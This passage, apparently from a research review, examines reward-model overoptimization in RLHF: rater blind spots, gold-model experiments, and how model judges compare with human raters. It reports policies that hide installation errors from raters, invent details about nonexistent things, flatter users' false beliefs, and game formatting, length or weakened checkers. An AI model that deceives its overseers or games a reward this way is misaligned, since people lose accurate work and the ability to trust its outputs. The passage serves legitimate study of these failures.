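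| Try the installation and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the rater thinks it is worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Lang and colleagues trained a reward model on the choices of a simulated rater with these beliefs and optimized a policy against that model. All ten runs ended with the policy that hides errors. If a gold model had learned this rater's preferences perfectly, its score would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 as a policy moved from logging errors to hiding them, while the policy's true value fell from 3.5 to 3. This is case D, and it would occur even though no reward model had made a mistake.

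More suspicion would help here. If the rater thought a silent log meant a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6, logging errors would look better than hiding them. But suspicion can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with a probability of 90%. Stopping after the driver would be best, with a value of 1, but the rater would see a silent log and estimate the value at −4.4. RLHF would instead favour trying the installation with full logging, which has an average value of −2.5 and which the rater does not undervalue.

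Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that at least one occurs whenever raters end up with a policy that is best by H but not by true value, V. If policy A is best by H but not by V, and policy B is best by V but not by H, then A has a higher average H and a lower average V, so its average H − V must be larger. For each policy, this difference equals the raters' average overestimation minus their average underestimation. Raters must therefore overestimate A more than B, underestimate it less, or both.

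Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, says in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the problem does not arise if the value people believe they are getting always equals the value they actually get. Good reasoning alone does not guarantee this, because even a perfect reasoner lacks the evidence to judge work that a robot does in a room without a camera. Emmons also agrees that the rater model is a generous assumption. Under it, raters make exactly the pattern of random mistakes that the learning method expects, so unexpected noise cannot explain the failure.

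Even developers who know the raters' beliefs exactly can only partly correct for what raters don't see. In the software example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only a weighted average of the values of these two outcomes, and a reward model can fit every choice while giving far too high a value to success with errors suppressed. Lang and colleagues tested a correction in four settings. It found the truly best policy in three of them, though they considered one of those successes luck. In the fourth, shown in the table above, the policy still hid its errors.

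The same can happen to raters who see everything but cannot judge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe what a rater cares about as a list of features, each with a value. V adds up these values according to how far each feature is really present, and H according to how far the rater believes it is present. The rater error is then

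H − V = sum over features of (believed strength − actual strength) · value.

One of Lang and Forré's examples is a proof that the rater is not competent to check. Suppose correctness is worth 10, the proof is wrong, and the rater is 90% convinced by it. The rater error is 9, even though the rater could see every line of the proof. Lang and Forré show that a developer who knows the rater's beliefs can recover the true values if, across everything the rater judges, those beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Otherwise some ambiguity can remain.

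This argument proves, for idealized raters, that rater error can remain even when the fit is perfect. We would have to measure real raters to learn how large their error is.

### The missing quantity

To tell case A from case B, one has to take the bad outputs that the proxy scores highly and find out what raters make of them. The quantity to measure is a conditional probability:

Pr( H high | P high, V low ).

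Among outputs that the proxy scores highly and the better check rejects, the share that raters approve indicates which kind of error the policy is exploiting. The cutoffs for "high" and "low" scores should be fixed before anyone looks at the results. If the share is near 0, the policy is mostly exploiting artifacts that ordinary raters can catch. If it is near 1, the policy is mostly exploiting errors that raters also make, and more ratings of the same kind will not expose them.

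Average scores cannot replace scores for individual outputs, because overrating and underrating can cancel out. If raters overrate half of the outputs by 2 points and underrate the other half by 2, the average of H − V is 0.

This probability also differs from the ordinary false positive rate, which several studies have measured, because it covers only the wrong outputs that earn a high proxy score, not all wrong outputs. The proxy imitates raters, so these outputs probably appeal to raters more than wrong outputs usually do. If the proxy fit raters perfectly, and P and H had the same cutoff, the probability would be 1, because raters would approve every wrong output with a high score.

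A better reward model can leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to see. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs that a weak proxy scores highly are wrong, and raters approve 5 of the 20. With a stronger proxy, 8 of 100 are wrong, and raters approve 6 of the 8. There are fewer wrong outputs, but raters miss 75% of them instead of 25%, and they approve one more wrong output than before. A developer needs to know both the number of wrong outputs and the share that raters miss.

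Estimating the share of errors that people would miss requires two judgments of each optimized output, one from raters under their usual conditions (H) and one from a better check (V). A gold model supplies only one, its score G. If G replaces both H and V, the share becomes the probability that G is high given that the proxy score P is high and G is low, which is zero by definition for every proxy and any amount of optimization.

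## Later experiments scored by learned gold models or known answers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers improved on the 2022 design in two ways. Some used stronger gold models and checked them against other models. Others tested policies on questions with known answers, which supplies verified quality (V) for those questions. None of these experiments includes rater judgment (H), but the better ones come closer to showing which errors a policy exploits.

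### Equally accurate proxies, different faults

The two proxies from which Wang and colleagues' Qwen policy learned such different faults were not equally accurate at first. After training on 20,000 comparisons each, the proxy built on Qwen predicted 86.6% of held-out gold labels and the one built on Llama predicted 79.7%. The researchers therefore cut the Qwen proxy's training data to 3,000 comparisons, which brought its accuracy down to the Llama proxy's. They trained both the Qwen policy and a small Llama policy against each proxy, with three runs for each of the four combinations. They also fixed their hypotheses and measures before each experiment and logged every later change.

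To see how much of a policy's progress was real by the gold standard, they put all scores on one scale and calculated

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score).

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in the gold score. An index above 1 means that the gold score fell. The table gives the index at the end of training and results on questions with known answers.

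| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
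| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The gold score levelled off instead of falling. In one run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen proxy, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, while the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. Across the four combinations, the gold score finished at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, the gold score started to decline. Gao and colleagues, whose gold scores fell clearly, had left the penalty out of most of their runs.

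A flat gold curve can therefore hide substantial exploitation. To find out what the policies were exploiting, the researchers removed one feature at a time from finished answers, left the rest of the text unchanged, and rescored them. For the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, headings, bullet points and other formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap between proxy and gold scores. Under the Llama proxy, formatting accounted for at most 4%, and lists of outside resources for about 5%. Best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, showed no formatting effect, so the policies had learned to exploit formatting during reinforcement learning.

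Length mattered too. The Qwen policy's answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or pieces of words) under the Llama proxy. But length and the removable features together explained at most half of the growth in the gap, so the rest had to come from what the answers said.

### Questions with known answers

The most important results are in the last three columns of the table, where the type of failure matches the proxy, whichever policy was being trained. Both policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of their answers. Of the two trained against the Llama proxy, one stopped answering 67% of ordinary factual questions and the other stopped answering 98%.

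The proxies' scores explain why. On answers written before reinforcement learning, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than admissions of uncertainty. The Llama proxy did not score invented details higher on the Qwen policy's answers, and after training it scored deflections higher.

Sycophancy, by contrast, did not clearly increase with training. Wang and colleagues asked 300 factual questions, sometimes adding that the user believed a particular wrong answer. Among replies that chose either the right answer or the suggested one, this suggestion raised the share of wrong answers before training by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy. Only the gold models penalized answers that matched the wrong suggestion, so those answers carried an unearned premium of 0.37 to 1.37 standard deviations. Even so, the effect of a wrong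 suggestion stayed within 9 points of its starting value in all four combinations.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a fault persists if it doesn't affect the proxy's score and grows if it raises the score. The same should hold for faults that a proxy learns from human raters. Optimization doesn't favor adding false claims when raters are indifferent to them, but it does when raters prefer them because they make an answer more specific. Blind spots are therefore dangerous when the error makes an answer more attractive, as the invented clinical trial does.

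These probes also allow a rough comparison of gold scores with verified quality. While the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, its average gold score on ordinary prompts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.7 standard deviations above the reference average. On the probes, its correct answers fell from 41% to 35% and its inventions rose from 83% to 97%. The gold models scored inventions about one standard deviation below honest admissions when they graded the starting policies' answers to the probes. But questions about nonexistent things are rare among ordinary prompts, so inventions barely affected the average. Someone who watched only the average gold score would have seen steady improvement followed by a plateau.

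A language model sorted the probe answers into categories such as correct, unanswered and invented. Of 50 labels checked by hand, one was borderline. This is a sound way to establish V, but without human raters it doesn't measure H.

### Agreement among models

Wang and colleagues checked their two gold models against judges from other model families, and the models largely agreed. The two gold models picked the same answer in 91.4% of test pairs. Two judges from Google's Gemma 4 family agreed with the gold score in 85% and 86% of pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with it in 87% of the pairs it decided.

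The agreement between the gold models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both belong to a series that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained on the same 26 million comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Human annotators verified only a small part of this data. Language models labelled much of the rest, using human-labelled examples as a guide, and the final, much larger stage of selection involved no people.

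Where annotators did take part, they worked unlike ordinary raters, because the protocol required them to check factual claims with a search engine and to test code by running it. Their labels are closer to verified quality than to a hurried judgment, which may be why the gold models penalized fabrications and sycophancy. But the labels are a poor substitute for those of raters who have no time to search, because a gold model that judges better than the average rater is worse at predicting what that rater would miss.

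On a benchmark of real human preferences, the Qwen-based gold model scored 70.6% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 67.7%. Some of the shortfall from 100% surely reflects disagreement among people, and the benchmark's pairs are not those on which the model judges agreed. Still, agreement of 85% or more among models does not measure how often they agree with people.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* shows how much can depend on the choice of judge. Its experiment used short stories, which have no answer key. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They used its labels to train two types of smaller proxies. Answer-Only judges give just a verdict, while Thinking judges write out their reasoning first. The policies learned from the proxies' choices between pairs of newly written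 stories.

Thinking judges matched the gold labels more often than Answer-Only judges at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak, as rated by the gold model. Training with one 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge led to clear overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's Elo rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore does not reliably predict how well it will train a policy. One reason is that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions, depending on which outputs they misjudge.

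The Answer-Only policies may not actually have written better stories. The gold model was itself an Answer-Only judge from the same Qwen family as the proxies, so it may have shared their preferences, a possibility that *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises but does not test. When the researchers had a different, larger Qwen model judge 80 pairs of stories, the Answer-Only policies won 42. The gold Elo ratings implied win rates of about 69% in one of the two settings and 82% in the other, but the actual rates were 42.5% and 62.5%. The researchers had chosen the point where each policy had its highest gold score, which exaggerates the expected margin, but the two judges plainly disagreed.

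A check of the stories found that, in one setting, 94% of those from the Answer-Only policy at its peak began with the same line. Neither type of score revealed this repetition. Human raters might also miss it if each read only one or two stories, but an editor reading ten in a row would notice it.

### Known answers in place of a gold model

For mathematics problems, experimenters can check the final answer and need no gold model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, did both and compared the results. They took 14 existing reward models, had each pick the best of up to 1,024 solutions to 500 problems, and scored the picks with a gold model and by whether the answer was correct. They summarized each reward model's overoptimization in one number,

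γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of KL, f is the fitted curve of the true standard, g is the fitted curve of the reward model's own score, and both integrals run from 0 to the strongest optimization tested. If the curves coincide, γ is 0. If the area between them is half the area under the true curve, γ is 0.5.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 solutions per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs for a smaller test that would predict it. Pairing a correct human solution with a wrong one by GPT-4, as a popular benchmark did, explained at most 3% of the variation in γ (r² ≤ 0.03). The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could tell the two apart without judging the mathematics. Tests with several right and wrong solutions from many models explained up to 94% of the variation.

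In this setting, the gold model was a fair substitute for the answer key, because the test designs that predicted γ well under one also did so under the other. But Kim and colleagues treat correctness as a clear and objective human preference. This merges H with V, which can differ because a rater without the answer key may not know which of two long derivations is correct.

In Kim and colleagues' results, the test that tracked γ most closely, with an r² of about 0.9, was not the best predictor of performance after reinforcement learning. It explained 74% of the variation in that performance, while another test explained more than 83%. They therefore recommend using γ to check benchmarks, but not as a target for them.

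An exact checker can also supply the true standard during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a policy to give a decision and the reasons for it against several deliberately weakened checkers, while an exact checker scored every output. With one weakened checker, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact checker for the same 150 steps raised the true score to 0.871, so the policy could learn the task and the weakened checker caused the decline. Another of the weaknesses did no harm, so the damage depended on the particular flaw, as it did with Wang and colleagues' two proxies.

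In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16 types of yes-or-no legal question with known answers. The proxy was a formula rather than a reward model, and it did not depend on the answer. It counted citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and words (0.3), each relative to the starting policy's average.

Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer. The instructions asked for a final line reading "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of outputs with such a line dropped from 90% to 10.9%. Outputs were limited to 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit. The policy therefore used all the available space, and in many cases the limit probably cut off the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned habit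 of avoiding commitment, and that a test with a higher limit would settle it. Of the roughly 35 remaining answers, 66% were correct, but there were too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed. The result also comes from a single training run.

The collapse in accuracy is poor evidence of a human blind spot, even though V was measured exactly, because a missing answer to a yes-or-no question is about the easiest failure for a rater to spot. The paper argues that the outputs would escape notice because lay readers take citations and Latin phrases for expertise. That may be true of the citations, since all 12 case names extracted from one set of outputs looked plausible in form, and one, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. The experiment also cannot show what a reward model trained on lawyers' or clients' choices would have learned, because the formula was never meant to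 predict anyone's preferences.

### The case for synthetic designs

Researchers keep running these experiments even though they can't identify human blind spots, and the obvious reason is that learned gold models are faster and cheaper than human raters. Aouad and colleagues needed gold scores for 600 answers to each of 1,000 training prompts and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, or about 1.6 million answers. At half a minute per answer, scoring them would take one person almost seven years of full-time work. Wang and colleagues' whole project took about 1,280 hours on a type of graphics processor that anyone can rent, and their check with Claude Haiku 5.5 cost 29 cents.

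Control is a better reason than cost, since more funding alone wouldn't provide it. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of random labelling mistakes by flipping a third of their 300,000 labels while keeping everything else the same, including the order of the comparisons. Their scaling law still fitted almost as well, with an R² of about 0.95. An experimenter can't hire the same human raters twice and change only how careful they are. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' matched proxies could differ in pretraining alone only because both learned from one labeller that labelled consistently.

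A fixed labeller also lets researchers repeat an experiment and compare methods on equal terms. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether fresh labels on the current policy's outputs reduce overoptimization, an effect Gao and colleagues had only calculated. They ran a range of designs through four rounds of labelling and training, with 1,000 new comparisons per round, and ran nearly every design with eight different random seeds. Each run produces its own policy, with its own outputs to label, so human raters would have had to make at least 24,000 comparisons per design.

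Overoptimization shrank from round to round, though a little remained after the fourth, and for most designs the gains tapered off after the third. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Developers can use this finding, and it would have been hard to get with human raters, because differences between designs would have been hard to separate from differences between raters.

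Defenders of these experiments also answer the complaint that a reward model is nothing like a person. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says experimenters choose a gold model much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws the analogy that a small proxy is to a large gold model as a large proxy is to a still larger "human" reward model. On this view, the absolute scores mean little, but the ranking of methods should carry over to human labellers. If one method copies a complicated labeller more faithfully than another, it will probably do so whether the labels come from a network or from people. A method that fails with perfectly consistent labels is also unlikely to succeed with human ones.

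This is a good argument for using synthetic experiments to choose among ways of reducing fitting error (P − H). But the analogy treats people as a labeller who is hard to copy and leaves out that people are sometimes wrong, which affects the advice. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a new round of labels corrects the proxy wherever the policy has found that it differs from the gold model. But if people prefer answers with invented citations, each round of their labels would reinforce that preference.

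## Whether learned judges make the same mistakes as human raters

Experimenters could replace human raters with a learned judge if it made the same mistakes on the same outputs. They could then take rater judgment (H) from the judge and verified quality (V) from an answer key. Studies that compare model judges with people mostly report how often the two agree, but an early attempt to simulate raters showed that an agreement rate can reveal very little.

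### AlpacaFarm's simulated raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced crowdworkers with prompts to OpenAI's models, at about a fiftieth of the cost, so that researchers could try out training methods before paying for human labels. To check the substitute, they had crowdworkers and GPT-4 each label pairs of answers that a 7-billion-parameter policy had written to 10,000 instructions. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized policies against it. They then measured how often the kind of labeller used in training preferred a policy's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

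GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, almost as often as a held-out crowdworker did (66%). (The researchers had dropped one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so agreement with GPT-4 had a small influence on which people it was compared with.) But when humans provided both the labels and the evaluations, the win rate rose with optimization and then fell, whereas it kept rising when GPT-4 did both. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 sampling far above reinforcement learning, while people gave reinforcement learning the higher win rate, 55% against 51%.

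Dubois and colleagues suspected that the labellers' consistency explained the difference. A single crowdworker's verdict differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, and a single GPT-4 verdict only 10%. A reward model can copy a consistent labeller more accurately, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. They therefore built a less consistent simulator from 13 annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. They also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. The rate of disagreement rose to 43%, and the win rate rose and then fell, as it had with human labellers.

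Most of this effect came from the random flips. In a separate best-of-n test, the 13 annotators produced no overoptimization when no labels were flipped. The researchers tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that made the curve fall. The curve therefore resembles the human one partly because the researchers tuned the flip rate.

The simulator worked well for its intended purpose of ranking training methods and existing models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, or 0.94 when limited to models that the researchers had trained themselves. It worked much less well for training a policy that people liked. Reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels gave a policy with a human win rate of 43%, about the same as the starting policy's 44%. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave 50%, and human labels gave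 55%.

People scored the human curve, so its fall shows that they could see something wrong with the overoptimized answers. An error they approved of would have raised the win rate. The answers to one sample question, "Who made Berlin?", suggest what such an error might look like. The starting policy replied in one sentence that the German people did, while the policy trained on human labels wrote a confident paragraph that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues told crowdworkers to consider accuracy, but also that a comparison would usually take no more than a minute. The researchers noted that the trained policies still made things up, and they could not say whether the policies had become more factually accurate.

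### One agreement rate, different errors

A rough calculation shows how different two labellers with nearly the same agreement rate can be. Suppose each crowdworker has a 74% chance of choosing the more popular answer in any pair. A crowdworker will then match the majority of three others about 66% of the time, as in AlpacaFarm. That majority will choose the less popular answer in 17% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the more popular answer would match the majority only 83% of the time. GPT-4's 65% agreement with the majority would mean it chose the less popular answer in about 27% of pairs.

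The crowdworkers' 26% and GPT-4's 27% are close, but under this assumption the crowdworkers' departures are random, so a large enough vote would remove them. GPT-4 gives nearly the same verdict each time, so most of its departures would remain.

The agreement rate also says nothing about whether a judge repeats the mistakes that people make as a group. Take 100 pairs of answers, and suppose that a better check finds the human majority right on 80 and wrong on 20. Two invented judges each agree with people on 65 pairs:

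| Judge | Agrees where people are right (80 pairs) | Agrees where people are wrong (20 pairs) | Agreement with people | Correct by the better check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49 | 16 | 65% | 53% |
| Y | 61 | 4 | 65% | 77% |

Judge X repeats 80% of people's mistakes and Judge Y repeats 20%. As a gold model, X would reward most of the human blind spots, and Y would penalize most of them. In general,

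agreement = h·s + (1 − h)·e,

where h is the share of pairs that people get right, s is the share of those on which the judge agrees, and e is the share of people's mistakes that the judge repeats. With h at 80% and agreement at 65%, e can be anything from 0 to 100%.

To measure e, researchers need human verdicts, model verdicts and reliable answers for the same items. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected all three on 3,957 items, including factual questions, bias judgments and plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The published shares imply that Sonnet was wrong on about 59% of the items the committees got wrong, but on only 20% of those they got right, so the errors overlap heavily but not completely. These figures may not carry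 over to the outputs of RLHF, because the researchers chose tasks that models find hard and no policy had optimized the material against a reward model.

Model judges' errors resemble one another's more than they resemble people's. In the same study, errors correlated at 0.41 between a model and the human committees, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the answers of nine models from seven developers with the majority answer of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 therefore provide 2.2 effective votes. All nine models opposed the human majority on 51 of 1,000 items, so a panel of models can agree unanimously on an error that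 most people do not make.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models together reproduced the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels. This casts doubt on AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators as a model of human variety.

### Shared preferences for form

The best-documented preferences that people and models share are about how an answer looks. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. They preferred answers with lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively.

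In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in larger collections. In about 50,000 votes by users of a public site for comparing chatbots, 39% of winning answers contained lists, against 32% of losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. GPT-4, judging other answers, favoured bold text more strongly, with 43% of its winners and 17% of its losers containing it. It also favoured emojis and links, for which people showed almost no preference.

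These counts could reflect a preference for lists, or better answers could contain more lists. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers for each feature, identical except that only one answer had the feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, and five of six open preference models did so in more than three-quarters. The open models chose the version with emojis in anywhere from 15% to 97% of pairs. No people judged these pairs, so the controlled evidence covers only the models.

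*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with human raters on the same altered answers. The models came closest to human preferences on structured formatting, with a calibration error of about 15%. On vague statements and jargon the error was above 50%, because the models favoured these features far more than people did. This suggests that people and reward models have a roughly similar liking for structure, but that much of the liking for jargon is a reward-model artifact.

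A slight preference in the labels can teach a reward model a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues added pairs favouring lists to a cleaned dataset of GPT-4 ratings made without human input. The added pairs equalled 0.7% of the data, and the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

### How a systematic bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how optimization can then enlarge such a preference. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For a prompt that contains such a belief, some of the starting policy's answers agree with it and others correct it. Suppose training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized reward described at the start, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The optimal policy is then

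π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer's probability grows or shrinks according to its reward. The share of agreeing answers rises exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

The reward gap can come straight from the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it, so Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on those pairs as

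B = average of log[ P / (1 − P) ],

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every such pair. Then B and the reward gap are both about 0.5. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree with the false belief, the optimal policy agrees in 29% of cases at β = 1, in 65% at β = 0.25 and in 97% at β = 0.1. At the lowest β, a mild preference among raters leads to almost uniform agreement, even though the reward model has no errors.

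B can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. If they favour it with a probability of 60% in three-quarters of the pairs but only 10% in the rest, B is negative because the strong preference against agreement in that last quarter outweighs the weak preference for it elsewhere. The average reward can also mislead under strong optimization, since a few agreeing answers with very high rewards may come to dominate.

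Randomly flipping labels can weaken a systematic preference but cannot create one. If 25% of labels are flipped, a 62% preference becomes 56% and a 50% preference stays at 50%. AlpacaFarm's random flips could therefore make the reward model less accurate and change the shape of the overoptimization curve, but they could not add a blind spot that people have and the simulated annotators lack.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged a model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This fits an earlier result from Wang and colleagues. Their proxies scored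 sycophantic and honest answers about the same, and their policies did not become clearly more sycophantic.

The test confirms the step from reward to behaviour. It does not confirm the step from raters to reward, because no raters judged these answers and real reward models fit their raters imperfectly. Evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic answers is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the sycophantic answer only about 50% of the time, while language models used as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A gold model that judged as those language models did would favour sycophantic answers, even though those raters did not.

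### From form to factual errors

A shared preference for length and lists can lead people and models to approve some of the same false claims. In AlpacaFarm, reinforcement learning on human labels increased the average answer from 278 characters to as many as 683. Longer answers usually make more claims, each of which may be wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who trusted fluent, well-structured answers, filled in gaps themselves and seldom checked details. A learned judge that rewards fluency and structure will favour some of these answers too.

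When the judge and the raters examine the same false claim, they may not both miss the error. Recognizing a wrong date, unlike noticing a list, takes knowledge or a search, and people and models differ in both. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and a model with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model was right on 87.7% of them and the human majority on 80.6%, but people did better on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, with 71.3% against 60.5%. The published figures imply that the model was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences and people on about 82%. A gold model as good as this one would penalize many false claims that raters approve, but would also approve some that raters catch.

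The overlap also depends on how raters work. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, close to the 62.5% without help. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The study did not establish that the help caused this fall. If the help did cause it, human labels collected this way would make a model judge look like a better substitute for people, because the raters would have adopted more of its errors.

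## Studies in which people rate the optimized outputs

If people rate the optimized outputs, researchers can measure the fitting error, P − H, directly. Among the four invented cases in the earlier table, human ratings distinguish case A, where the outputs average −0.5, from case B, where they average 1. But no one checks the raters' judgments, so case B counts as a success. Cases C and D still look identical because raters give both sets of outputs 1.5. A rise in a human-rated curve can therefore mean either better outputs or more persuasive errors.

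### The human curve for summaries

Stiennon and colleagues measured such a curve in 2020, two years before the gold-model experiment. They trained policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, and paid labellers compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit posters' own. Under light optimization, the labellers liked the summaries more. Under heavier optimization, their preference was lower than the reward model predicted, and eventually it fell as the scores rose. The policy that wrote the "pls halp" summaries had moved 250 nats from its starting point. The project's two final policies, trained against later reward models, stopped at 14 and 18 nats, and labellers preferred their summaries to the posters' own about 70% and 61% of the time.

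According to OpenAI's post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best summaries in this test had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. This fits the view that quality later fell because further optimization produced outputs unlike those the reward model had learned from.

Human ratings also showed that the reward models exaggerated labellers' preference for longer summaries, which an experiment without human judges could not have shown. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other people compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people and reward models both preferred the edited version nearly 90% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward models preferred it only 63–66% of the time.

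Optimized outputs may also be harder for people to judge. When two labellers compared two summaries by the same 6.7-billion-parameter policy, they agreed 71% of the time before reinforcement learning and 60% of the time after it. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, it is most likely because the optimized summaries were closer to one another in quality.

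This task should produce few blind spots, because labellers can check each summary against the whole post. But an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), encountered one. Its labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. The labellers liked text copied from the original, and the policy learned to copy. A curve of the labellers' ratings would have shown success. The researchers saw the problem only because they also judged the summaries themselves.

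The researchers addressed this problem in 2020 by changing the raters. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so that nobody gained by rushing. The contractors trained on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, received regular feedback, and wrote down what each summary meant to them before they saw the post. The researchers dismissed those who performed worst. The contractors' ratings matched the researchers' idea of quality more closely than untrained people's would have, so the 2020 curve probably understates how much ordinary raters would approve of the optimized summaries.

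Raters sometimes give a surprising verdict because they have noticed real faults in the reference text. In a test on news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, which came from highlights on the news site. The researchers looked at the 20 of 143 cases with the strongest preference. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10, it contained information not in the article.

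### Predicting the curve from repeated ratings

Because human ratings are expensive, developers want to predict how much people will like optimized outputs before doing the optimization. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) offers a way to do this when the optimization is gentle. The method requires a set of outputs that have each been rated by several people. It uses one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' combined scores as the standard. In some tests, a model supplies the proxy scores instead, and human ratings are used only for the standard.

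The human tests involve no training. Choi and colleagues imitate optimization by giving each output in a fixed set a weight proportional to exp(t·P), where P is its proxy score. At t = 0 all outputs count equally, and as t rises, more of the weight goes to outputs with high proxy scores. This is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with t in place of 1/β. The gain is the weighted average human rating minus the plain average. With d again for the square root of KL, their law is

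gain ≈ A·d + B·d².

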